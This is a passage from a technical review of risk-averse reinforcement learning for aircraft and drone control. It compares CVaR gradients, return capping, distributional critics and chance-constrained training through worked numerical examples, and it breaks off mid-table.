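With α = 0.05, the tail of a batch of 100 flights contains five flights. The fifth lies exactly on the estimated quantile and has a weight of zero, so four flights determine the update. In the pitch task, the simulator would compute 300,000 time steps for this batch, and the algorithm would use 15,000 of them. A designer who wants 100 tail flights per update has to simulate 2,000 flights. At a tail level matched to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, about one flight in 12 million would belong to the tail, which makes plain sampling infeasible.

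The algorithm also discards the successful flights, whether they scored well because the air was calm or because the policy happened to try a good strategy. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The long route has the better CVaR, although its average return is lower.

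Training used α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per update. The standard CVaR agent took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer that route. In most updates, the worst 5% were all episodes in which the agent reached neither the target nor the guard and scored exactly −32.

Such ties can also make the gradient vanish, because R − q is zero for every tail flight if they all have the same return. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if 25% of episodes share the lowest score, the chance of escaping this within a million updates of this size is below one in ten million. Training on a flight task can stall in the same way if every crash ends the episode with one fixed score and a quarter of early flights crash. Exact ties are rare with a continuous tracking loss, so the problem arises mainly with fixed crash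 penalties and with rewards that have a floor, such as the −1 in the pitch task.

### Getting more out of each batch

Greenberg and colleagues instead start training at α = 1, which is ordinary risk-neutral training, and lower α to its target over the first 80% of the run, so the policy can learn from good strategies while it is still exploring. They also add a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad episodes and generates those conditions more often. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler.

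For example, if severe gusts occur in 1% of flights and the sampler raises that to 20%, each gusty flight should get a weight of 0.05. In their experiments, Greenberg and colleagues kept all weights between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. That lower limit would raise the weight of each gusty flight to 0.2, four times what it should be. This would make the policy err towards caution, but training would no longer optimise exactly the CVaR that the designer chose.

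In the maze, the agent found the long route only when both changes were used. When α was lowered gradually without the sampler, the agent took the short route, and the sampler alone did not reduce its blindness. In a driving task with α = 0.01, a car had to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader made 20 random decisions per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop. The new method lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare collisions of the risk-neutral driver. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than risk-neutral training. The sampler should suit flight simulation, where the designer controls gusts, mass and sensor noise, but it can only emphasise conditions that the designer has thought to vary.

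In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) use a method that needs no control over the conditions. They keep every flight but replace each return above a cap C with C, then maximise the average. They prove that this gives the policy with the best CVaR if C is the α-quantile of that policy's returns. The worst fraction α of flights contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the average, and the cap limits the contribution of the rest to (1 − α) · C. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so any policy with the same capped average must also reach both and have the same CVaR.

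Suppose controllers A and B were the only candidates and α = 0.2. A has the better CVaR, so the cap C is A's 0.2-quantile, −130. The capped averages are −130.7 for A and −165 for B, so ordinary training on capped returns would pick A.

Nobody knows C in advance, so the algorithm moves it towards the current policy's α-quantile after each batch and keeps it above a minimum that the designer sets. In a harder version of the guarded maze, with α = 0.05, return capping found the long route in all six training runs. PPO restricted to the worst 5% of episodes found it in two of six, and the plain CVaR gradient found it in none. On a road-navigation task, the restricted PPO did about as well as return capping in six of eight runs but never learned to reach the goal in the other two.

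Mead and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which a simulated craft lands with thrusters. They added a random bonus for landing on the right, with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100, so a risk-averse policy should land on the left. Policies trained with return capping learned to land on the left without becoming overcautious. But the usual minimum for C did not work reliably here, so they had to take the minimum from a trained risk-neutral policy, which required another 400,000 simulation steps. In the mazes, policies took the short route when the minimum was too high. This sensitivity is the method's main weakness, since the designer of a new flight task would not know the right minimum either.

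*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second update to the CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of all quantiles from 0 to α, so raising those quantiles raises CVaR. Unlike CVaR, a quantile can be calculated with a step-by-step recursion even when the policy is being optimised, so a critic can learn it from every step of every flight, including good flights. For each flight, the algorithm picks a random quantile level below α, computes the policy update for that quantile and mixes it with the CVaR update.

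Each update used only 20 episodes, so the plain CVaR gradient had just two episodes to learn from at α = 0.1 and four at α = 0.2. Results were averaged over ten runs. In a maze, the proposed method settled on the long route, while return capping did so in only some runs. In Lunar Lander, only the proposed method's rate of landing on the left approached 100%. On a pole-balancing task, it earned high returns while staying out of a noisy region.

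These results don't settle which method is better. In Luo and Delage's version, the extra reward for landing on the right averaged zero, so landing on the left didn't reduce the average return. In Mead and colleagues' version, landing on the left reduced it by 70 points. Luo and Delage also ran return capping without PPO's clipped updates, and they leave open whether their quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting policy.

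### When the best plan changes in flight

*Static* CVaR is the CVaR of a whole flight's loss, calculated at take-off. Its time inconsistency is easiest to see in a two-stage flight.

Suppose a drone meets a strong headwind on 20% of its flights and loses 100 points in the first half of each. It can then cross a ridge or fly around it. It loses 10 points by crossing, or 90 if there is turbulence, which has a probability of 20%. It always loses 40 by flying around. On flights without a headwind, it loses 20 points in total and has no choice to make. The designer sets α = 0.2.

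At take-off, the worst 20% of flights are exactly the headwind flights, so CVaR is their average loss. Crossing the ridge adds an average of 26 points to the loss and the detour adds 40, so the best plan is to cross. Halfway through a headwind flight, the headwind is already certain, so the worst 20% of the remaining outcomes are those with turbulence.

| Route after a headwind | CVaR at take-off | CVaR recalculated halfway |
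|---|---|---|
| Over the ridge | 126 | 190 |
| Around the ridge | 140 | 140 |

Both calculations are correct, but the second covers only the worst 20% of headwind flights, which are 4% of all flights. The designer asked about the worst 20% of all flights.

*Iterated* CVaR, also called nested or dynamic CVaR, removes the conflict by working backwards. It calculates the CVaR of the last stage in every situation, picks the best action there, and treats the result as a fixed loss when it calculates the CVaR of the stage before. Here it chooses the detour, and recalculating later never changes the plan. However, it overstates the risk of the ridge plan, which it values at 190 even though the worst 20% of flights under that plan lose 126 on average.

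The gap can widen with every stage, because each stage can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by up to 1/α. At α = 0.05, the weight can grow by a factor of up to 20 after one stage and 8,000 after three. If iterated CVaR were applied 100 times a second to a flight with new gusts at every step, it would soon be close to planning for the worst case. Algorithm designers still find it attractive because the recursion is simple. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use it in a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. They prove that the error in the planner's estimate of the iterated CVaR shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated futures.

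### Adding the accumulated loss to the state

A policy can also follow the plan made at take-off throughout the flight, provided its inputs include the loss so far. Once the designer fixes the threshold s in the CVaR formula, training only has to minimise the average overshoot, max(L − s, 0). During the flight, the policy then needs only the aircraft's state and the remaining allowance, which is s minus the loss so far.

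In the ridge example, s = 100 is one of the optimal thresholds. A headwind flight has already lost at least 100 points by halfway, so every further point counts equally, and the policy crosses the ridge because that route has the lower average loss. A flight that reached the ridge with no loss could still lose 100 points before any counted, and it would lose fewer than that on either route.

Chow and colleagues explain that, besides the current state, a policy that optimizes CVaR needs only the accumulated reward and the time. Mead and colleagues include the accumulated reward in the state. Luo and Delage leave it out of the policy's inputs for simplicity, so they may miss the best policy. If a flight controller uses it, two aircraft in the same physical state could receive different elevator commands because one of them had tracked badly 20 seconds earlier. A designer might reasonably accept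 a slightly worse CVaR to avoid that.

In the classic form of this approach, the final overshoot is the only reward, so in the pitch task the policy would get just one signal for 3,000 commands. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads that signal over the flight by penalizing each step for the overshoot it adds. With a threshold of 100, a step that raises the total loss from 95 to 103 gets a penalty of 3, and each later step gets a penalty equal to its full loss. The penalties add up to the final overshoot.

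Without discounting, these step rewards are the same as those in return capping with C = −100. The advance is mainly theoretical. If every step reward is zero, a critic that predicts zero everywhere is perfectly consistent with its own next predictions, so training on an endless task can settle on that useless answer. Muni and colleagues prove that with redistributed rewards, the critic's recursion has only one bounded solution, the correct one.

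The method was tested on a small grid, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding craters. The robot lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each crater it entered, and it sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The algorithm divided the allowance into 5,000 levels and learned a policy for all of them in one run, which covered every α from 0.01 to 1. Over 10,000 test episodes per policy, the policies for small α had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy and entered fewer craters.

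The method's error bound grows as α shrinks. With 5,000 levels, α = 0.05, and the pitch task's rewards and discount factor, the proof would guarantee only that the error in CVaR is at most about 79 points on a 100-point scale. The actual error may be far smaller.

### Decompositions that return the wrong policy

Another family of algorithms tracks the tail level instead of the accumulated loss. In the ridge example, the level rises from 0.2 at take-off to 1 after a headwind, because every headwind flight is in the tail. The policy should then minimise the average loss. Tracking the level this way gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy. A separate 2015 paper by Yinlam Chow and other co-authors used this method to search for the best policy, and many later algorithms did the same.

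*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the search can fail no matter how finely the algorithm divides the tail levels. The counterexample has α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting situations. In the first, a risky action returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action returns 0. In the second, the only action returns 10. The overall CVaR is 0 with the safe action and −14 with the risky one, so the best possible value is 0.

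The decomposition gives 4, which no policy can achieve. The correct tail levels depend on the policy, but the algorithm chooses the best action for each level separately before finding the levels that give the lowest total. At the levels that give 4, the two actions tie in the first situation, so the algorithm could return the risky policy while reporting a CVaR 18 points better than the real one, making the policy look safer than it is.

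Godbout and Durand (2025) found a further limit in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. In their example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at the same tail level but each require a different action there, so no single policy based on tail levels can be optimal for all three.

The corresponding decomposition for EVaR can be wrong even for a fixed policy, but a corrected one for VaR works. Methods that track the accumulated loss are unaffected. A designer who adopts a published CVaR algorithm should therefore check which variable it adds to the state. The designer should also estimate the CVaR from new flights of the finished policy instead of relying on the algorithm's own estimate.

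### Benchmarks and flight tasks

None of the experiments in these papers uses an aircraft or a drone. Chow and colleagues tested their constrained method on a stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements, and Trinh and colleagues used planning benchmarks. Lunar Lander comes closest to flight, but its hazard is random noise in the score rather than anything that happens to the craft. Hau and colleagues mention drones as an application of risk-averse learning and cite a 2021 study that uses CVaR to assess the energy risk of multirotor flights. Seres and colleagues did train risk-sensitive controllers for a simulated Citation, using a distributional critic, which estimates the whole distribution of future returns.

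## Training with an estimate of the whole range of outcomes

A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of the future return, and the actor can train on whichever quantiles matter for safety. The critic learns from every step of every flight, so it avoids the CVaR gradient's main weakness of discarding all but the worst few flights in a batch. However, its predictions are least reliable in the far tail, and acting on them at every step does not generally minimise the risk of the whole flight.

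### Learning quantiles

Let Z(s, a) be the discounted return after action a in state s, treated as a random quantity. The *distributional Bellman equation* is

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ · Z(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the policy's action there. The critic takes its predicted distribution for the next step, shrinks it by γ and shifts it by the reward. For a fixed policy, repeating this leads to the correct distribution from any starting guess. That guarantee fails when the policy keeps changing in response to the predictions, as it does in training.

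Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent the distribution by N numbers, each standing for a share 1/N of the outcomes. With N = 4, the numbers estimate the quantiles at levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the midpoints of four equal slices. *Quantile regression* trains each one separately. For an estimate z at level τ and a target y, the loss is

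τ · (y − z) if y is above z

(1 − τ) · (z − y) if y is below z

At τ = 0.125, a target below the estimate costs seven times as much per point of error as one above it. The estimate therefore sinks until only one target in eight lies below it, which makes it the 0.125-quantile. The slope of the loss depends only on which side the target is on, so the update is

z ← z + step size × (τ − share of targets below z)

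In the background section's example, an ordinary critic predicted −9.0, received a reward of −0.1, predicted −8.0 for the next state and moved towards −8.02. Suppose a distributional critic has the same averages but predicts −12, −9, −8 and −7 now, and −14, −7, −6 and −5 for the next state. Multiplying the second set by 0.99 and adding the reward gives targets of −13.96, −7.03, −6.04 and −5.05, which again average −8.02. With a step size of 0.4:

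| Level τ | Old estimate | Share of targets below | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −12 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −12.05 |
| 0.375 | −9 | 0.25 | +0.05 | −8.95 |
| 0.625 | −8 | 0.25 | +0.15 | −7.85 |
| 0.875 | −7 | 0.50 | +0.15 | −6.85 |

The average prediction improves from −9.0 to −8.925 while the lowest quantile gets worse. An ordinary critic would have learned only the improvement.

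Most implementations use a *Huber* version of this loss, which squares errors smaller than a threshold κ, usually 1, to make training smoother. In flight control, much of the spread in returns may fall inside this threshold. For example, an average return of −120 over 3,000 steps corresponds to a discounted return of only about −4 at any moment. Inside the threshold, the loss produces *expectiles*, which resemble quantiles but usually lie closer to the mean. For a normal distribution much narrower than κ, the estimate at the 5% level settles about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, while the true quantile is 1.6 below, so the critic would understate the tail. A designer can reduce this error by lowering κ or scaling up the reward. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes a recent network that learns quantiles and expectiles together.

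### Making the quantile level an input

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed list of levels with a network that takes the level τ as an extra input and returns the quantile at that level. The network expands τ into 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, passes them through a layer and multiplies the result by the features computed from the state. Each update draws new random levels, so the network learns the quantile as a continuous function of τ. On six Atari games, eight levels for the predictions and eight for the targets gave most of the benefit.

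Risk aversion clearly raised the average score on two of those games, but CVaR with α = 0.1 lowered it on two others. Distributional critics had already improved results when the policy maximised the plain average. Across 57 games, the 2017 algorithm reached a median score of 211% of the human level, against 79% for the ordinary version. Nobody has fully explained this improvement. If a flight controller improves after getting a distributional critic, the comparison therefore needs to include a risk-neutral version with the same critic to show whether risk aversion helped.

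### The distributional soft actor-critic

Ma and colleagues introduced the distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) in 2020, and Seres and colleagues adapted it for the Citation. It adds implicit quantile networks to soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for keeping its commands varied. One update goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws 256 stored steps at random from a memory of up to a million.
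2. The current policy picks a command a′ for each next state. Slowly changing copies of two critics predict its return at eight random levels, and the algorithm keeps the lower prediction at each level.
3. It subtracts η · log π(a′|s′) from each of the eight predictions, multiplies by γ and adds the reward. These are the targets.
4. Both critics predict the return of the stored action at eight more random levels. The quantile loss averages over all 64 pairs of prediction and target.
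5. For the actor, the algorithm draws 16 levels and passes each through a *distortion* Ψ, which shifts them towards the bad end. The average of the critic's quantiles at the shifted levels is the distorted value Q_Ψ.
6. The actor's weights move to reduce this loss:

η · log π(a|s) − Q_Ψ(s, a) + 400 · ( ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖ + ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ )

The first term is the *entropy* term. The policy outputs a mean and a spread for each control surface and draws its command from that distribution. Log π is lower when the spread is wide, so the term encourages exploration, and the algorithm adjusts the weight η to keep the spread near a set target. As a side effect, the critics learn the distribution of a return that includes the exploration bonus. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) calls this the *soft random return*. Its quantiles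 also reflect the policy's random commands, so a designer can't read the CVaR of the tracking loss directly from a DSAC critic.

The last term penalises jerky control. It compares the command in state s with the command in a slightly perturbed state s̃ and with the command one step later. Without such a penalty, learned controllers often move the surfaces so abruptly that they track worse, waste power or damage actuators. The weight of 400 is large. If commands range from −1 to 1, a change of 0.01 between steps adds a penalty of 4 points, about as much as the typical discounted tracking loss. The distortion does not affect this penalty, which also applies to a sharp elevator movement that a stall recovery might need.

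A different algorithm, also called Distributional Soft Actor-Critic, learns a Gaussian distribution instead of quantiles. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) builds on it. A Gaussian cannot represent the outcomes of a controller that usually flies well and occasionally stalls. A Gaussian fitted to controller B's ten flights would put the average loss of the worst 10% at 331, but the flight that stalled had a loss of 480.

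### Two ways to weight the same quantiles

CVaR uses the distortion Ψ(τ) = ατ, so the algorithm draws levels only between 0 and α. The Wang transform uses Ψ(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − λ), with the sign of λ chosen so that a positive value means caution. Seres and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Here is how each measure weights controller B's flights:

| Share of flights | Risk-neutral | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Wang, λ = 0.5 |
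|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% (the stall) | 10% | 50% | 22% |
| Next 10% | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Next 30% | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| Best 50% | 50% | 0% | 31% |
| **Value of B** | **−120** | **−285** | **−168** |

CVaR gives no weight to outcomes outside the tail, so training on it does not reward an actor for improving a good flight. The Wang transform keeps some weight on every quantile, which suits a controller that must also track well in ordinary air. But the transform is only mildly risk-averse at λ = 0.5, where it multiplies the weight of a crash that happens once in 10,000 flights by about 6, compared with 20 for CVaR at α = 0.05.

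### Changing the risk level after training

When a vehicle chooses from a short list of actions, one trained quantile network can work for several risk levels. At each decision, the controller uses the network to estimate the quantiles for every action, averages the quantiles that correspond to the chosen risk level, and picks the action with the best average. Changing the risk level changes only which quantiles the controller averages.

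An aircraft with continuous elevator commands has no finite list of actions to compare, so it needs an actor to choose them, and an actor trained under one particular distortion has learned to maximise return only for that distortion. Choi and colleagues solve this by giving the risk level to both the actor and the critic as an input and training on many levels at once. Their wheeled robot could then change its risk level without retraining. They point out that a level suited to keeping clear of pedestrians may be too cautious for a narrow passage.

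The critic also needs the risk level because the returns it predicts depend on how the vehicle will act later. *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (2022) explains that the distortion leaves the formula for the critic's loss unchanged, but the next action in the target has to come from the risk-dependent policy. A critic trained on risk-neutral behaviour and then used at α = 0.25 still predicts the returns of risk-neutral behaviour.

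The simplest choice is a fixed level α, as on the Citation. A schedule can lower α during training, as Greenberg and colleagues do, or could change it by phase of flight, with more caution near the ground. Adaptive methods set α from a signal in flight, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the spread of the lowest predicted quantiles, which a nano-drone developed at Delft uses. Adaptation depends on an informative signal, and a distance sensor, for example, does not measure gusts.

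A fixed risk level is also easier to test than an adaptive one, because the rule that adjusts the level becomes part of the controller. A fault in that rule could make the aircraft take too much risk.

### A range of preferences instead of one level

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single CVaR level with a separate weight for each quantile. During training, its method, PAIQN, draws random weights at each decision and picks the action that scores best under them. The weights are very uneven at first and become almost equal as training continues.

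After training, the controller scores each action by a weighted average of its estimated return quantiles, using the weights that make this average lowest. The weights' Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, can be at most ρ. Each quantile z gets a weight proportional to exp(−λz), so low returns count more. The controller finds λ numerically for each action.

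Zhang and colleagues ran two simulated navigation tasks. In one, a boat with an 11-beam sonar crosses water with vortices it cannot sense. The hardest setting has eight vortices and ten obstacles, and the tests covered 150 layouts. In the other, a drone with four single-beam range sensors flies through rooms with up to 11 obstacles. The tests used three sets of 100 layouts. The comparison methods were DQN, which learns only averages, and an implicit quantile network (IQN).

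| Method | Boat, hardest setting: success | Drone: success | Drone: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 66.7% | 40.2% | 23.7% |
| IQN, best fixed level | 73.3% | 70.2% | 6.2% |
| PAIQN, best fixed level | 82.7% | 84.0% | 7.5% |
| PAIQN, least favourable weights | 86.7% | 84.3% | 7.0% |

The boat reached its goal more often and collided less. The drone also reached its goal more often, but it did not collide less than with the ordinary quantile network. The drone's whole gain came from a drop in flights that neither arrived nor collided, from about 24% to 9%. Completing more flights is a real improvement for a delivery drone.

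Most of the benefit probably comes from better exploration in training. PAIQN beats the ordinary network even when both act risk-neutrally, by 82.7% to 73.3% on the hardest boat setting. Zhang and colleagues prove that the random weights stop affecting what the critic learns, so training approaches the ordinary risk-neutral solution, apart from an error caused by using a finite number of quantiles.

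The caution added at run time is very small. Scoring actions under the least favourable weights within distance ρ is equivalent to using EVaR with α = e^(−ρ). ρ was 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone, giving α = 0.995 and 0.9999. For a normal distribution, these values lower the score by 0.1 and 0.014 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the Wang transform with λ = 0.5. On the boat, the new weights gained four percentage points over the best fixed level, or six layouts out of 150.

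The boat performed far worse when it was made more cautious. At α = 0.25, PAIQN succeeded in 8.7% of the hardest layouts and collided in 90.7%, counting departures from the test area as collisions. The ordinary network's success rate fell to 17.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to discarding three quarters of the predicted distribution. It may also contribute that the controller chooses its current action cautiously while its predictions assume risk-neutral choices later. Lowering α on a trained network does not necessarily make it safer, so a designer has to test every level that the controller may use.

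The method handles only a finite list of actions, and the extra calculation takes about 12 milliseconds. That is acceptable for navigation but longer than the 10-millisecond step of the Citation's inner loop.

### Adding a risk penalty to the critic's loss

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) keep action selection risk-neutral and add a penalty to the quantile loss. A separate cost records safety violations, and the penalty grows when the CVaR of that cost exceeds a limit. They estimate the cost distribution by placing a small bell curve on each recorded cost, to get a smoother tail from few samples.

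A simulated wheeled robot was tested among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas, in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. It reached 239 goals with plain quantile regression, 329 with a penalty on the average cost and 448 with the CVaR penalty. The average violation costs were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, so the CVaR penalty helped the robot reach more goals but did not make it measurably safer than plain quantile regression did.

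It is also unclear how the penalty works. The algorithm calculates it from stored costs, which don't depend on the network's current weights, so the penalty in the published formula has no gradient to update those weights. The identical results for α = 0.1 and α = 0.05 are consistent with this. A designer should see the experiment repeated before relying on it.

### Errors in the predicted tail

With eight random levels per stored step, about one step in three includes a level in the worst 5% of outcomes, and fewer than one in 100 includes a level in the worst 0.1%. The network also receives each level τ as 64 cosines, none of which changes by more than about 0.02 between τ = 0.001 and τ = 0.0001, so the network can hardly distinguish a one-in-1,000 outcome from a one-in-10,000 outcome. The official failure targets correspond to far lower levels, where the network's output is an extrapolation.

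Learned quantiles can also cross, which true quantiles can't do. For example, the predicted 0.05-quantile may be higher than the predicted 0.10-quantile. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to estimating each quantile separately, without constraining their order, and warns that it can lead to the wrong action. Crossing within the tail doesn't affect CVaR, because the average doesn't depend on the order. But if crossing puts a stall's loss at a level above α, CVaR leaves it out. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, prevent crossing with non-negative activation functions, so the predictions can't fall as the level rises.

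A harder problem is that the quantiles do not measure uncertainty caused by missing data, as both papers by Dabney and colleagues stress. One remedy is to train several distributional critics. The spread within each critic's predictions then indicates randomness in the outcomes, and disagreement between critics indicates missing data. DSAC does a weak form of this by training two critics and using the lower prediction. If one predicts −4 and the other −10, it uses −10. But both critics learn from the same memory and the same targets, so they can make the same errors.

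A designer can check the critic's estimates against simulated returns. Dabney and colleagues ran a fixed policy 1,000 times from one starting point in a small windy maze and compared the returns with 32 learned quantiles, which converged towards the simulated distribution. The same test from a near-stall state would show whether the critic's estimate of the worst 5% of returns is realistic, based on about 50 of the 1,000 flights. It would provide little evidence about events that happen once in 10,000 flights.

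### Distorting each decision

This kind of training would not optimise the CVaR of a whole flight even with a perfect critic. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves this with an example with two decisions in a row. Each time, the learner can take −5 for certain, or gamble on 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The goal is to maximise the CVaR of the total return at α = 0.1.

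| Plan | Possible totals | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble twice | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 79 |
| Gamble once | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 |
| Never gamble | −10 | −10 |

Gambling twice is by far the best plan. But at the second decision, a policy based only on future returns chooses the safe option, because it scores −5 and the gamble scores −10. At the first decision, given that the safe option will follow, playing safe scores −10 and gambling scores −15, so the policy plays safe again. It ends up with −10 when 79 was available. DSAC distorts the return at every state in its memory, so it has the same flaw, which is related to the time inconsistency of CVaR.

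Zhou and colleagues' algorithm gives the policy the history of the flight and evaluates the total return, including rewards already received. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) combines a distributional critic with an augmented state for risk measures that mix several CVaR levels. Muni and colleagues point out that a 2026 method of this kind still has the same sparse training signal as the classic accumulated-loss approach.

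On the Citation, discounting mostly limits the critic's estimates to rewards in the next second or two, so the distortion makes the policy cautious about the near future rather than about the worst 5% of flights. That may be a sensible way to avoid an imminent stall.

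## Training under a limit on the probability of failure

A limit on the probability of failure is closer to official safety targets than a CVaR objective is, but it gives a policy less to learn from. The result of each flight shows only whether it stayed safe, not how close a safe flight came to failure. Researchers therefore train on substitutes for the limit. Some substitutes make the policy far more cautious than the limit requires, and others leave it slightly unsafe.

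### One yes-or-no result per flight

Drones often have to stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, class this as a constraint that must hold at every step. No controller can guarantee that in unbounded gusts, so the designer allows a small probability δ of leaving the corridor at any point in a flight of T steps. This is the whole-flight limit from the section on safety requirements, usually called a *joint chance constraint*:

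P(safe at step 1 and step 2 and … and step T) ≥ 1 − δ

Training should find the policy with the best average return among those that keep the probability of failure within the limit. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions instead of attempting this directly.

The obstacle is the failure indicator, which is 1 if the flight was unsafe at any step and 0 otherwise. A slightly different elevator command almost never changes it, so its derivative with respect to the commands is zero nearly everywhere. Policy gradients avoid this derivative by making the commands of unsafe flights less likely. If g is again the gradient of the log-probability of a flight's commands, then

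∇P(unsafe) = E[ g, counting only unsafe flights ]

The formula is exact, but estimates from it are noisy. At a failure probability of 1%, a batch of 100 flights contains one failure on average, and 37% of batches contain none. An equivalent formula counts only safe flights. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this formula updates the policy only when every step of a flight is safe, which is rare early in training. If each step is safe with an independent probability of 99.9%, only 5% of 3,000-step flights are safe throughout.

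Grading near misses by distance gets more information out of each flight. *SIGN* (2025) describes a network that predicts the probability of a collision from a drone's depth image and next command. Half of the network's training labels are either zero or one, and the other half vary smoothly with the distance to the obstacle.

### The union bound

The most common substitute for the joint constraint comes from the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

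P(unsafe at one or more steps) ≤ sum over t of P(unsafe at step t) = E[ number of unsafe steps ]

Researchers limit this expected number to δ, and an ordinary critic can learn to estimate the number from every step of every flight. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this limit is conservative, meaning that any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original limit.

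With δ = 0.01 and 3,000 control steps, the average probability allowed per step is 0.01/3,000, or about 3.3 in a million. This is correct only if no flight has more than one unsafe step. An aircraft that exceeds its angle-of-attack limit usually stays beyond it for a while. If each excursion lasts one second, or 100 steps, an expected 0.01 unsafe steps per flight allows only one unsafe flight in 10,000. The policy then has to be 100 times safer than the one in 100 the designer asked for, which reduces its tracking performance.

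Ending the episode at the first unsafe step solves this, because the count can then never exceed one. But it can give a crash a lower cost than a completed flight, as the section on safety requirements showed. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show that a policy that minimises the average cost of all flights will use its allowance of failures to lower the cost of some flights. They give the example of a crashed quadcopter, whose battery use doesn't matter but still lowers the average. They instead minimise the expected cost of safe flights only, which requires extra information in the state. They tested this method on a simulated wheeled vehicle among obstacles.

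### Penalties and multipliers

The designer still has to combine the constraint with the return. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a feedback control problem, in which the weight on safety is the control input and the fraction of safe flights is the output. Each update has five steps:

1. Simulate a batch of flights and count the fraction p that are safe.
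2. Calculate the shortfall, Δ = (1 − δ) − p.
3. Add Δ to a running total I, which can't fall below zero.
4. Set the weight λ to K_P · Δ + K_I · I, or to zero if that is negative.
5. Move the policy's parameters along (∇J + λ∇p)/(1 + λ), where J is the average return.

With K_I = 0, this is a penalty method, which corresponds to the proportional part of a PID controller. The penalty weight falls to zero with the shortfall, so a small K_P leaves the policy permanently short of the limit, and a large K_P makes training oscillate. With K_P = 0, it is the Lagrange multiplier method from the section on CVaR training, which corresponds to the integral part. This method removes the permanent shortfall but reacts late and can overshoot.

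Overshoot is worst under strict limits. Suppose 99.9% of flights must be safe and only 20% are at first. The shortfall is about 0.8, so the total reaches 8 after ten updates at that level. Once every flight is safe, the shortfall is −0.001, and the total takes 8,000 updates to return to zero. The policy stays far too cautious in the meantime. The *separated* version of the method stops adding to the total while the shortfall is large. In the car-following experiments, it added nothing when the shortfall was above 0.2, and only 30% of the shortfall when it was between 0.05 and 0.2.

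The longer version of the work, *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021), reports a safe fraction of 90.0% ± 1.8% over five runs, against a required 90%. Training therefore settles at the limit with no margin, and some runs probably finished below 90%. A designer who needs the limit to hold should train with a stricter one.

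### Gradients through a model

If the designer has a differentiable model of the vehicle, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy shifts each simulated path. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, use this to avoid most of the conservatism of the union bound. Each update simulates 8,192 runs of 80 steps and counts the safe ones. If enough are safe, the policy follows the gradient of the return. Otherwise it also moves to reduce the expected number of unsafe steps, with a weight that grows with the shortfall in safe runs. A smooth curve replaces the 0-or-1 cost of each step so that it has a gradient. The method uses the union bound only to set the direction of this correction, which stops once enough runs are safe.

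In the test, a simulated car had to follow another closely for eight seconds while keeping the gap above 2 metres.

| Method | Safe runs, 90% required | Return | Safe runs, 99.9% required | Return |
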